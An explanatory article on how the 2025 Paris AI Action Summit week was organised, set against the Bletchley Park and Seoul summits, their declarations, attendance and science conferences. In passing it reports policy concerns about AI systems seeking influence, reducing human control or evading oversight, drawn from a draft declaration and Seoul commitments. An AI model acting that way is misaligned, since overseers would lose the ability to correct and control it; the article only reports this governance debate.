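# The format of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, from the science days to the Grand Palais

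## The AI summits and the calendar of the Paris week

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of summits at which governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern the technology. France built a longer programme around the summit, from 6 to 11 February, and called it the AI Action Week. The week included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend for the public, the summit itself at the Grand Palais, a day for companies and investors, and about a hundred side events, most of them run by outside organisations.

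The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a small meeting on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France widened the agenda for the Paris summit to five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first of the summits in the Global South. Switzerland plans to host the fifth at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026).

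The series has had little fixed structure. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Guest, Cass-Beggs and colleagues, called it an "improvised sequence" and urged the organisers to formalise it. Before Paris, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, had similarly called for a regular schedule, a focused agenda and a more transparent way of naming hosts in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Because the format was so loose, France was free to change the size and subject of the summit from those of the Bletchley Park meeting.

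### How a summit text comes about

The main document of each summit is a declaration, which governments may sign or decline. It is not a treaty, so parliaments do not ratify it and courts cannot enforce it. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes the Paris text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", as a "non-binding instrument". A state can therefore join one declaration and stay out of another with little legal consequence. The United States and the United Kingdom are both missing from the signatories in the Élysée's version of the Paris text, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). A year later both endorsed the New Delhi text, according to the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit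 Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). That text was easy to endorse because it describes almost every charter, platform and set of principles in it as "voluntary", and for the most part the signatories only "take note of" them.

Officials of the host country usually draft a text before the meeting and send it to other governments, whose ministries comment on it. The hosts revise the text, and each government then decides whether it can sign. By the time the leaders meet, they mostly just have to endorse the text and give their speeches.

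The dates support this. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that Britain published the declaration on the first day of a two-day meeting. The second day's discussions therefore cannot have altered it. The EU's member states received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration nine days before the gathering of 19 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final version differs from that draft only in spelling and grammar.

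Delegations settle texts early partly because they need approval at home. The European Commission, for example, needs the member states' consent before it endorses even a non-binding statement for the Union, and they consent to a particular document. A delegation whose approval covers one document has reason to resist new wording on the day, though it may still accept a small change.

What happens at the summit itself can still matter. A government may insist on a late edit, withhold its signature, or agree with some of the others on something outside the declaration. At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, a day after the declaration came out, several countries and the companies developing frontier AI agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, as the UK government recorded in its chair's statement. Of the early achievements that Guest and colleagues credit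 to the summit series, only the Bletchley Declaration is a statement by governments. The others are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises companies made at the Seoul summit, and an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

### Depth of negotiation and its signs

Depth of negotiation means how far the parties bargain over specific commitments, as opposed to reading prepared statements or endorsing a finished text. Larger meetings plausibly make for shallower bargaining, if only because each delegation gets just a few minutes to speak. But diplomats bargain in private, largely by correspondence between ministries. Outsiders seldom see this bargaining, so they have to infer its depth from traces in the public documents. Three such traces are useful.

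A specific commitment names who will do what, and by when. The Bletchley Park agreement on testing comes fairly close, since it provides for governments to test the next generation of models before release. A sentence in which the signatories "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", as in the New Delhi declaration, commits nobody to any action. By this measure, the declarations have been weak throughout. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the Bletchley Declaration and described this as unsurprising in a first compromise between rivals with conflicting legal systems. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported no concrete commitments from New Delhi. The small meeting at Bletchley Park also produced vague wording, so vague wording in Paris would not prove that the six-day format was at fault.

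One sign is whether the text changed at the meeting, which can be checked by comparing the last draft in circulation with the version that governments signed. This comparison is easy to make but also easy to misread, because an unchanged text may be the outcome of weeks of hard argument between officials, and even a change of one verb may have been hard to agree on. It is better evidence of where the bargaining took place than of how much there was.

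Another question is whether the parties fixed any follow-up, such as a date, a responsible body or a promise to report back. At Bletchley Park, the participants agreed to return to some more ambitious safety policies at the summits in Korea and France, which at least gave the next hosts a task. Before Paris, GovAI argued that the credibility of the series depends on participants fulfilling the safety commitments they had already made. Nobody seems to have been given the job of checking whether they did. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, undertook to track what the participants had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out.

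### The six days

The calendar below follows the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) and the official programme in the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Admission details come from the organisers' announcements.

| Date (February 2025) | Event and venue | Organiser | How one got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Science days: conference "AI, Science and Society", campus of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | No admission rule in the host's announcement; live broadcast on YouTube |
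| 8 | Cultural weekend, first day: Bibliothèque nationale de France, François-Mitterrand site | Ministry of Culture | Open to the public, free |
| 9 | Cultural weekend, second day: Conciergerie | Ministry of Culture | Open to the public, free |
| 10 | Forum day: conferences, round tables and demonstrations, Grand Palais | French government, with India as co-chair of the summit | Invitation |
| 10, evening | Dinner, Élysée Palace | President Emmanuel Macron | Personal invitation, for heads of state and government and a few leading figures in AI |
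| 11, morning | Leaders' plenary, Grand Palais | France and India | Invitation, for heads of state and government and high-level guests |
| 11 | Business Day, Station F (a start-up campus) | Bpifrance, France Digitale, Numeum and Station F, with support from the economy ministry | Separate invitation |
| 10, evening, and 11 | Side events, including one on democracy at the École normale supérieure and one on the environment at the Ministry for the Ecological Transition | Third parties and ministries | No common rule in the official programme |

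Only the weekend was clearly open to everyone. The French Ministry of Culture promised free entry at both sites in *Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, annonce le week-end culturel*. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris's *AI Action Summit Conference* gives no terms of entry, but people elsewhere could follow the talks online, according to *AI Action Summit 2025*, a notice from 3IA Côte d'Azur, an AI institute on the Riviera.

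For the summit itself, the organisers wrote that they had invited companies and civil society groups "on an inclusive basis", in recognition of their commitment to the action the summit promoted. This approach can bring in people from many countries and professions, but it leaves the host to decide whose commitment merits an invitation.

The Business Day had separate admission. Varza (2025), in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F*, warned guests that other summit invitations did not automatically admit them, and France Digitale's *Business Day* also described entry as by invitation only. The leaders' plenary and the Business Day took place on the same date in different parts of the city, so hardly anyone could have followed both in full, even with invitations to both.

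Some official meetings were not on the ministry's public calendar. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an existing intergovernmental group, was due to meet in an expanded format on Sunday 9 February with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, to agree on a plan for the year. Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025) also announced a meeting at the Élysée between political leaders and the heads of European companies.

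Official sources give two separate counts of about a hundred events. One covers the "Road to the Summit", a series of preparatory events around the world in the preceding months, and the other covers the events in Paris at the close of the week. The French Foreign Ministry counted the Business Day among these Paris events "in the margins of the Summit". The government's press release on the day, La French Tech's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), described it as an integral part of the official programme. The second description fits better, because the economy ministry supported the day and the summit's press office helped to announce it.

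### France's reasons for the long format

In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers listed inclusiveness first among their reasons. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, called it the watchword of the preparations. Their argument was roughly that AI affects work, culture, energy and public debate in every country, yet only seven countries take part in all the major international initiatives on it and 119 take part in none. They concluded that decisions made by so few will lack knowledge and legitimacy, so the process has to admit more states, along with companies, researchers and civil society.

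This is a reasonable case for wide consultation but a weaker one for six days of events. France had already set up five contact groups, one for each theme, in which officials, companies, researchers and civil society prepared proposals from summer 2024. It could have consulted just as widely and then held a short closed meeting.

The wish to show AI to the public explains more of the calendar. Bouverot wanted to "demystify" the technology and move the conversation "from science fiction to reality", with a week of demonstrations in all fields. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told the technology news site Maddyness that the government had three sets of aims (societal and cultural, economic, and diplomatic) and that the weekend would particularly serve the first. The subject changed along with the format. Varza, who ran Station F and was also the summit's envoy for innovation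 and culture, recalled that discussion at Bletchley Park had been about threats and existential risks, whereas Paris was also meant to bring out the opportunities.

According to the press kit, the discussions would "begin with science", with leading researchers presenting their work, and the week would culminate in the summit. The Institut Polytechnique announced its conference as a prelude to the leaders' meeting, and on 10 February it published an account, *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The order of events suggested that the politicians would decide after the scientists had spoken.

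A few months earlier, France had described the week rather differently to its European partners. In its note to EU ministers, in the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024), it gave each part a purpose. Researchers would share their findings on the science days, artists would show their use of AI at the weekend, and participants from all sectors would "mingle and interact" at the Grand Palais on 10 February. At the plenary, leaders would "share the Summit's key deliverables", which the contact groups had been working on since June. The French government did not say in either document how a result from the science days, or a complaint from the cultural weekend, would reach the people drafting the declaration.

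The parts of the week shared some people and exhibits. The Institut Polytechnique announced that Bouverot would open the science conference. The winners of a state innovation programme were to show the same projects at the Grand Palais on 10 February and at Station F the next day, according to the French government's *France 2030 & IA* (2025). These links do not show that one event influenced decisions at another. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found that, across the series, governments had widened participation, but groups outside government and business still had little power over agendas and outcomes.

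The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had approved the text of the declaration by the evening of 6 February, the first of the science days. Other governments could still ask for changes, so a lecture, debate or demonstration during the week could have influenced the text only by prompting one of those late changes. Otherwise, any effect it had must lie elsewhere, for instance in business contracts, public opinion or the agenda of a later summit.

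## How the Bletchley Park meeting worked

At Bletchley Park, too, governments had agreed the text before the discussions began, so the closed sessions of 1 and 2 November 2023 served other purposes.

### The programme

The first day opened with a plenary, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, spoke first, followed by speakers from leading AI countries and members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that evaluated the risks of advanced models. The delegates then split into four parallel round tables on the risks of frontier AI, and later into four more on what should happen next. A panel on AI in education ended the day.

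Half of the session chairs came from governments and half from research institutes and civil society, according to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Block | Subject of the round table | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
| Risks | Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
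| Risks | Loss of human control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister |
| Risks | Integration into society, including bias and election disruption | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| Responses | What developers should do | Michelle Donelan |
| Responses | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Responses | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
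| Responses | What scientists should do | Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser |

British government researchers opened the round tables by presenting their early work. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the summit as the prime minister's representative, described one of the presentations to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). In that presentation, a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when details in the question suggested that the person asking was working class.

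On the second day the meeting split into two sessions. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, chaired a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries. The organisers invited nine developers to Sunak's session: the seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The governments taking part were those of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, together with the EU.

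China took part in the first day and in the ministers' session, but not in Sunak's session, which was about testing AI models. When an MP asked whether the Chinese had objected to the testing, Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement. He said the organisers had always planned one session for like-minded countries only, because the tests would be intrusive and the governments involved already cooperated on security. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

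In a later ChinaTalk interview, Matt Clifford said the summit had a global layer, which the organisers expected from the start to be "thin", and a layer among Western countries that was "quite thick and getting thicker". All 28 countries therefore discussed general statements about risk, but the organisers limited the talks on testing to ten countries, the EU and nine companies.

### Who had a place

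Clifford announced beforehand that about 100 people would attend. Tech Monitor reported that he wanted a rough four-way split between cabinet ministers, heads of companies building frontier AI, academics and representatives of international civil society. He said the guest list had to be far shorter than that of a UN climate conference because Bletchley Park is a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, many start-ups and investors were interested in coming, but Clifford wanted to confine the company places to firms building the most powerful models, since the meeting was about those models. He denied that this would let the large firms "pull up the drawbridge" behind them, arguing that they were the ones that needed scrutiny.

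The meeting was larger than he had said. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports approximately 150 representatives over the two days. Even if all of them had sat at four round tables at once, each table would have had fewer than forty people.

The official list of confirmed attendees, also called *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host:

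- 46 academic and civil society bodies
- 40 companies and related organisations
- 27 governments
- 7 international organisations

Companies were thus a minority of the entries. The organisers had also relaxed their own rule, since the 40 included Sony, the defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK, none of which built frontier models. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States, as UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported.

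The government published this list only on 31 October, the day before the summit. It contains no personal names, so outsiders cannot work out how many seats each group had. When a member of Parliament later asked for lists of those invited and those present, the minister only referred to the list of organisations (Bhatti, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Journalists could not enter the round tables. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, they learned about the discussions from a livestream in which the chairs reported back at the end of the first day, and from participants who were willing to talk. One participant, the Dutch digital minister Alexandra van Huffelen, compared the companies' accounts of their own safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework" and said that many people in the room had found them inadequate.

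The government published short summaries of all eight round tables the same day. On 3 November it published three more from the second day under the same title, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Officials had gone over the points with the chairs. The summaries show which subjects came up and roughly where people agreed, but they attribute no view to any person or country. The summary of Teo's round table mentions a possible pause in some aspects of frontier AI development, and McLean's includes the advice to discuss open and closed release of models "but not too heatedly".

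### When governments agreed the declaration

The delegations agreed the declaration's text before they arrived at Bletchley Park. British officials had circulated a draft dated 16 October and aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the meeting, according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. In her opening speech, before the round tables began, Donelan thanked the delegations for the work they had done "in advance of arriving" to agree the text, and told them that it had come out that morning (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). LBC's *‘World-first’ Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) reported the agreement by 11:52.

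The government announced in its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), that the countries had reached their agreement "today" at Bletchley Park, but only the formal adoption can have happened that day.

The governments bargained over the wording in the second half of October, as shown by the differences between the draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted and the final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the draft, the potential for catastrophic harm came from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, which became their "most significant capabilities" in the final version. The drafters had also written of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", but the governments settled on "unintended issues of control relating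 to alignment with human intent", which drops the idea that an AI system might seek anything. The word "dangerous" occurs several times in the quoted passages and nowhere in the declaration, though it remains in the press release, in a phrase that matches the draft.

Someone evidently found the first version too alarming. Clifford would not tell MPs who had taken which side, but he named three subjects on which large questions remained: whether developers should release powerful models as open source, so that anyone can use and alter them; whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues; and the position of the many countries that will use AI systems without building any.

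The countries that attended were not exactly the same as those that endorsed the declaration. Chile endorsed it but is not on the list of confirmed attendees. New Zealand is on the list but did not join the declaration until October 2024.

### What the closed sessions produced

The main result of the ministers' session on the second day was an agreement among all the countries present to support a "State of the Science" review of frontier AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, would lead the writing, and his deadline was the next summit, then about six months away. Each country would nominate someone to an advisory panel. The British had already proposed the panel and an annual report in documents that accompanied the October draft.

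The UK government published the agreement on testing from Sunak's session as a statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

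The statement contains many qualifications, such as "depending on their circumstances" and "as appropriate". Clifford conceded to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The British testers had asked only for access to the models in the form that the public would have, not for their weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Still, the statement names its parties and is more definite than any passage in the declaration.

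The participants probably worked out little of the statement during the session itself. Three leading companies had agreed during the summer to give the Taskforce access to their models, and Clifford called the statement a continuation of that work. Seven companies had also published their safety policies on 27 October, shortly before the summit. The session brought heads of government and company leaders together to extend an arrangement that Britain had begun on its own.

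In the round tables and the second day's discussions, participants made more ambitious proposals, which they put off until the summits in Korea and France. The government listed these in the chair's summary. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer has shown it to be safe, or that public testers should examine models early in training. Another proposal was an infallible off-switch for any AI in critical infrastructure.

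### The "missed opportunity" letter

Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners objected to it in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, and the site nen.press printed it in full. The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a "closed door event", too focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted a place for people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm or borrowers unfairly profiled by a lender. Amnesty International signed, as did union federations that together represent hundreds of millions of workers, Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported.

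Some people in the technology business also complained. Ekaterina Almasque, an investor, told Tech Monitor that without prominent start-ups, the participants might not know what was happening in the industry when they made decisions.

Emran Mian, the senior civil servant for digital technologies, answered for the organisers when he and Clifford appeared before the committee. He argued that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical bodies worried about existential risk. He said civil society groups had attended the summit, as the published list showed. Clifford added that one of the opening presentations had been about bias and social harms. The government had also held four official events with outside bodies before the summit. One was a private round table at the British Academy, which said the results of these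 events were meant to "feed directly into the Summit planning".

The list of attendees supports part of this answer. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on present harms, as well as the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had signed the letter. But it includes no trade union, and an earlier discussion at a learned society is a poor substitute for inviting one. Van Huffelen, who attended, also asked for more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

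A seat at a round table would have let the unions question the companies directly and perhaps get workplace harms into the summaries. But the governments had already finished the declaration. To change it, the unions would have needed a hearing while officials were still drafting it. The British Academy's round table took place on 12 October, four days before the date on the draft.

### Seoul in 2024

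Britain originally announced the second summit as a "mini virtual summit" that South Korea would co-host. It took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders held a small meeting online on the first day, and ministers held a larger one in person in Seoul on the second.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries had joined Sunak's session on testing at Bletchley Park. Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the ministers' text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant, but China did not join the statement. Eight countries that joined it, including Kenya, Mexico and the Netherlands, are not on the list of participants. A government could apparently endorse the text without being listed as a participant, as Chile had a few months earlier.

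Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and to publish a safety framework based on those thresholds by the French summit.

The ministers made a related commitment to develop proposals, with companies, researchers and civil society, on the point at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They, too, meant to have the proposals ready before the summit in France. The French organisers inherited the subject and the deadline, but no single government had taken charge of the work, and the Paris declaration contains no such thresholds.

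## The science days at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris

The Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools, opened the summit week with its conference "AI, Science, and Society" on 6 and 7 February. The conference took place on the École Polytechnique campus in Palaiseau, south of Paris.

Thierry Coulhon, the institute's president, explained in News Tank's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l’économie, la société, l’humanité »* (2025) that the Élysée and the summit's general secretariat had suggested the conference. This suited him because he was already looking for an occasion to launch the next phase of Hi! PARIS, the institute's AI centre. The organisers first planned to cover the foundations of AI and its use in science, then found this too narrow and added its effects on society. Coulhon said that speakers on work or the economy would talk as scientists,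 and that the conference would not encroach on the summit's geopolitical discussions.

Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley and the French research institute Inria, was the general chair, and Éric Moulines of École Polytechnique was the local chair. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* lists both among the ten members of the scientific committee, who all came from French universities and public research bodies.

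Participants registered online. Coulhon's invitation, ENSAE Paris' *Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY" !* (2025), appeared on 8 January with a link and no conditions. High demand forced the organisers to close registration, with more than 4,000 people expected. IP Paris later counted over 3,800 participants, about 25 times as many as at Bletchley Park.

By the same count there were 94 speakers, 12 plenary sessions, 9 keynotes, 7 symposiums and 9 round tables. According to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Program*, four symposiums ran in parallel from 2.10 pm on the first day, on foundation models, generative AI, the mathematics of machine learning, and trustworthy AI. Three more ran side by side the next morning, on sustainability, health, and the sciences and humanities. The speakers included researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Meta.

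### What the speakers argued

Jordan opened by attacking the ambitions of the large AI companies. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he called their plan to turn all human knowledge into one superintelligent system "nonsense" and said the race to build the biggest language model would be ruinous.

Jordan's alternative came from economics. He wanted researchers to treat AI as part of a market in which people, companies and machines respond to one another's choices. Such a market is in equilibrium when no participant can gain by changing only their own choices. He argued that governments should regulate these systems "at the level of their equilibria, not at the level of the underlying algorithms".

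One of his examples was privacy, some of which users give up in return for a service they value. A regulator following Jordan would work out what bargain users and the provider would reach under different rules, and choose the rule that leaves people best off, rather than dictate how the provider's algorithm handles the data. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025), a safety engineer at the University of York, admired the talk but objected that real trade-offs are more complex than a game between two parties. McDermid wanted to add safety engineering, sociology and ethics to Jordan's mix of disciplines. Jordan's approach also fits harms that build up over many transactions better than it fits a single catastrophic accident, which was a large part of the worry at Bletchley Park.

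Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke about the limits of current machine learning. He argued that no system will reach human intelligence by training on text alone, because it also needs a "world model", an internal picture of how the physical world behaves, which babies acquire by watching and touching things. He estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in four years, more than the largest language models had read. This assumes about two million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second for twelve waking hours a day. The comparison is of raw data only, and successive images of the same room contain a lot of repetition.

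He also warned that the errors of language models lead to "exponential divergence". In the usual argument, a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word and never recovers, so an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 1%, that is about 37% for 100 words and less than 1% for 500. The conclusion does not apply to a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes.

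LeCun advised abandoning generative models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). He dismissed the opposite view as coming from people with financial interests. HEC Paris, a business school that helped found Hi! PARIS, pointed out that Meta had an interest too, since it was betting on smart glasses that would give AI visual input.

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, said "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how to design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy. She rejected leaving the matter to technical experts or the market. On this view, an AI system could pass every safety test and still do political damage, for instance by moving decisions from elected bodies to a few companies.

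The economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said that AI was already speeding up coding and research, but that its effect on the whole economy would depend on education and public investment. Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, was more optimistic about growth because he expected AI to help people find new ideas, such as new materials and products. Faster discovery can raise the rate of growth itself, whereas cheaper production of existing goods raises output once. The two positions are compatible, since a country might need education and public investment to get the growth Aghion expected.

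### The "consensus" on artificial general intelligence

IP Paris, which hosted the conference, reported a consensus there that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people in every field, "does not yet exist and may never come to fruition in its classical definition". The programme included no vote or joint text on the question.

Jordan, the conference's chair, said on the opening day that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will happen someday, I don't say it won't," but he called the claim that it was close "hype and hysteria", according to Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). LeCun disliked the term AGI because he considers human intelligence itself quite specialised, and he doubted that AI would reach the human level without a change of method. The speakers came closer to agreeing that language models would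 not lead to AGI.

That view has fared badly since. General-purpose AI kept improving rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and work without supervision, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Leading systems reached gold-medal standard in mathematics in 2025 and have improved considerably since. Much of this progress came from combining language models with reinforcement learning, both of which LeCun had advised researchers to drop. That progress does not settle whether the same approach will lead to AGI. LeCun still says that AI lacks world models, and in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* his example was that no self-driving car learns as fast as a 17-year-old. This is a fair point about physical skills, but it no longer justifies dismissing language models in general.

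### The International AI Safety Report

The other scientific contribution to the week was the review that governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to support. The United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it, and its AI Safety Institute supplied the secretariat. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The full report appeared on 29 January 2025, eight days before the science days.

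Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the number of experts as 96, which the British government rounds to 100. A group of academics wrote the report, and an advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio and the writers considered the panel's comments but did not have to accept them. The process was modelled on that of the UN's climate panel, except that governments did not approve the summary line by line. A government could therefore welcome the report without committing itself to any sentence in it.

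The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. It identifies subjects for further research, including how fast capabilities will advance, how the models work internally, and how to design them to behave reliably.

French and British ministers connected the International AI Safety Report with the summit. In the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust", and Peter Kyle, her British counterpart, said the report would support decision-makers.

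The report had an hour on the second afternoon of the science days, 7 February. Bengio presented its findings at 2.05 pm and then joined a discussion with three other researchers and Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI. McDermid, who had contributed to the report, recalled that Bengio was most concerned about the pace of change, which had been significant even since the writers finished in late 2024. The discussion covered cyberattacks, AI systems acting on their own, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Participants broadly agreed that reducing the risks would take policy as well as engineering, and that effective regulation can help innovation.

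The summit's declaration does not mention the report, as the computer scientist Alistair Knott observed in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. At a workshop on national AI safety institutes that Knott attended during the week, speakers complained that the summit should have given the report more attention. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* called it "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", and cited a former Chinese ambassador's view that it was too long to read.

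### The safety researchers' parallel conference

While Jordan and LeCun were speaking in Palaiseau, many of the researchers most worried about AI were meeting in Paris. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new non-profit led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, held its first conference on the same two days. The OECD hosted it at its headquarters at La Muette, in the west of the city. Entry was free but by invitation, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or propose a talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Others could watch a livestream.

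The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio spoke at both conferences. Knott's notes record some of the arguments. Stiglitz said the main problem is social and political, because AI companies' interests differ from society's, and he wanted regulation and taxes to correct this. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody knows how to control AGI and that nobody needs it, since more limited "tool AI" can deliver the benefits people want, such as better medicine. He concluded that preventing AGI would be in the interests of both the United States and China.

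Knott had the impression that the Palaiseau conference drew more opponents of regulation, and reported that LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" there. Palaiseau also had safety sessions on 7 February, with talks by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. But the two conferences were held on the same dates, so many researchers had to choose between them. The audience at La Muette consisted mainly of people already committed to AI safety, as the Center for AI Policy conceded in *IASEAI '25* (2025).

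That conference closed three days before the summit opened, with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. But the association had no formal role in preparing the summit, and delegations had no obligation to respond. More safety events took place alongside the summit later in the week.

### Whether the conference prepared the political decisions

The organisers made large claims for the science days. At the opening, Coulhon told the scientists that they had a responsibility to give world leaders their insights and questions. IP Paris wrote afterwards that the conference "paves the way for major AI decisions" and would influence public policy.

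There is no record of a joint statement, a report to the leaders' plenary, or a rapporteur tasked with presenting the results at the Grand Palais, as one would expect if the conference in Palaiseau had fed into the summit. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' early outline, *AI, Science and Society*, ended with a closing speech at 6.30 pm on 7 February, but the detailed programme ends with a round table and lists no closing speech. The institute published recordings of the talks, its own account of the two days, and *Global AI Insights*, a series of interviews with speakers, all aimed at the public. The declaration's opening sentence, in the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, lists "academic and research communities" among those who gathered on 10 and 11 February, after the conference had finished.

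Some sessions were closer to government business. On the morning of 7 February, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on risk thresholds for frontier AI, which the Seoul summit had left for Paris to address. One panel, which included a nuclear safety specialist, debated whether thresholds are a good idea. A second, with people from the UK institute, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed how to set them. The subject and speakers were well chosen, but it was late to be debating whether to have thresholds.

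The OECD also launched a survey of more than 6,000 firms on algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. A representative of the International Trade Union Confederation sat on the discussion panel. The longer programme made room for unions, which the Bletchley Park summit had not, but they took part in a lecture-theatre discussion rather than the negotiations. Another round table discussed the planned UN scientific panel on AI, which governments had already agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The UN panel now exists, and the General Assembly heard a briefing on it in June 2026.

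Personal contact was a more plausible way for researchers to influence the French government. Bouverot opened the conference, and three French ministers came during the two days. President Macron had dinner with a group of researchers that included LeCun, Bernhard Schölkopf and Francis Bach on the evening before it began, according to ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI scientists.

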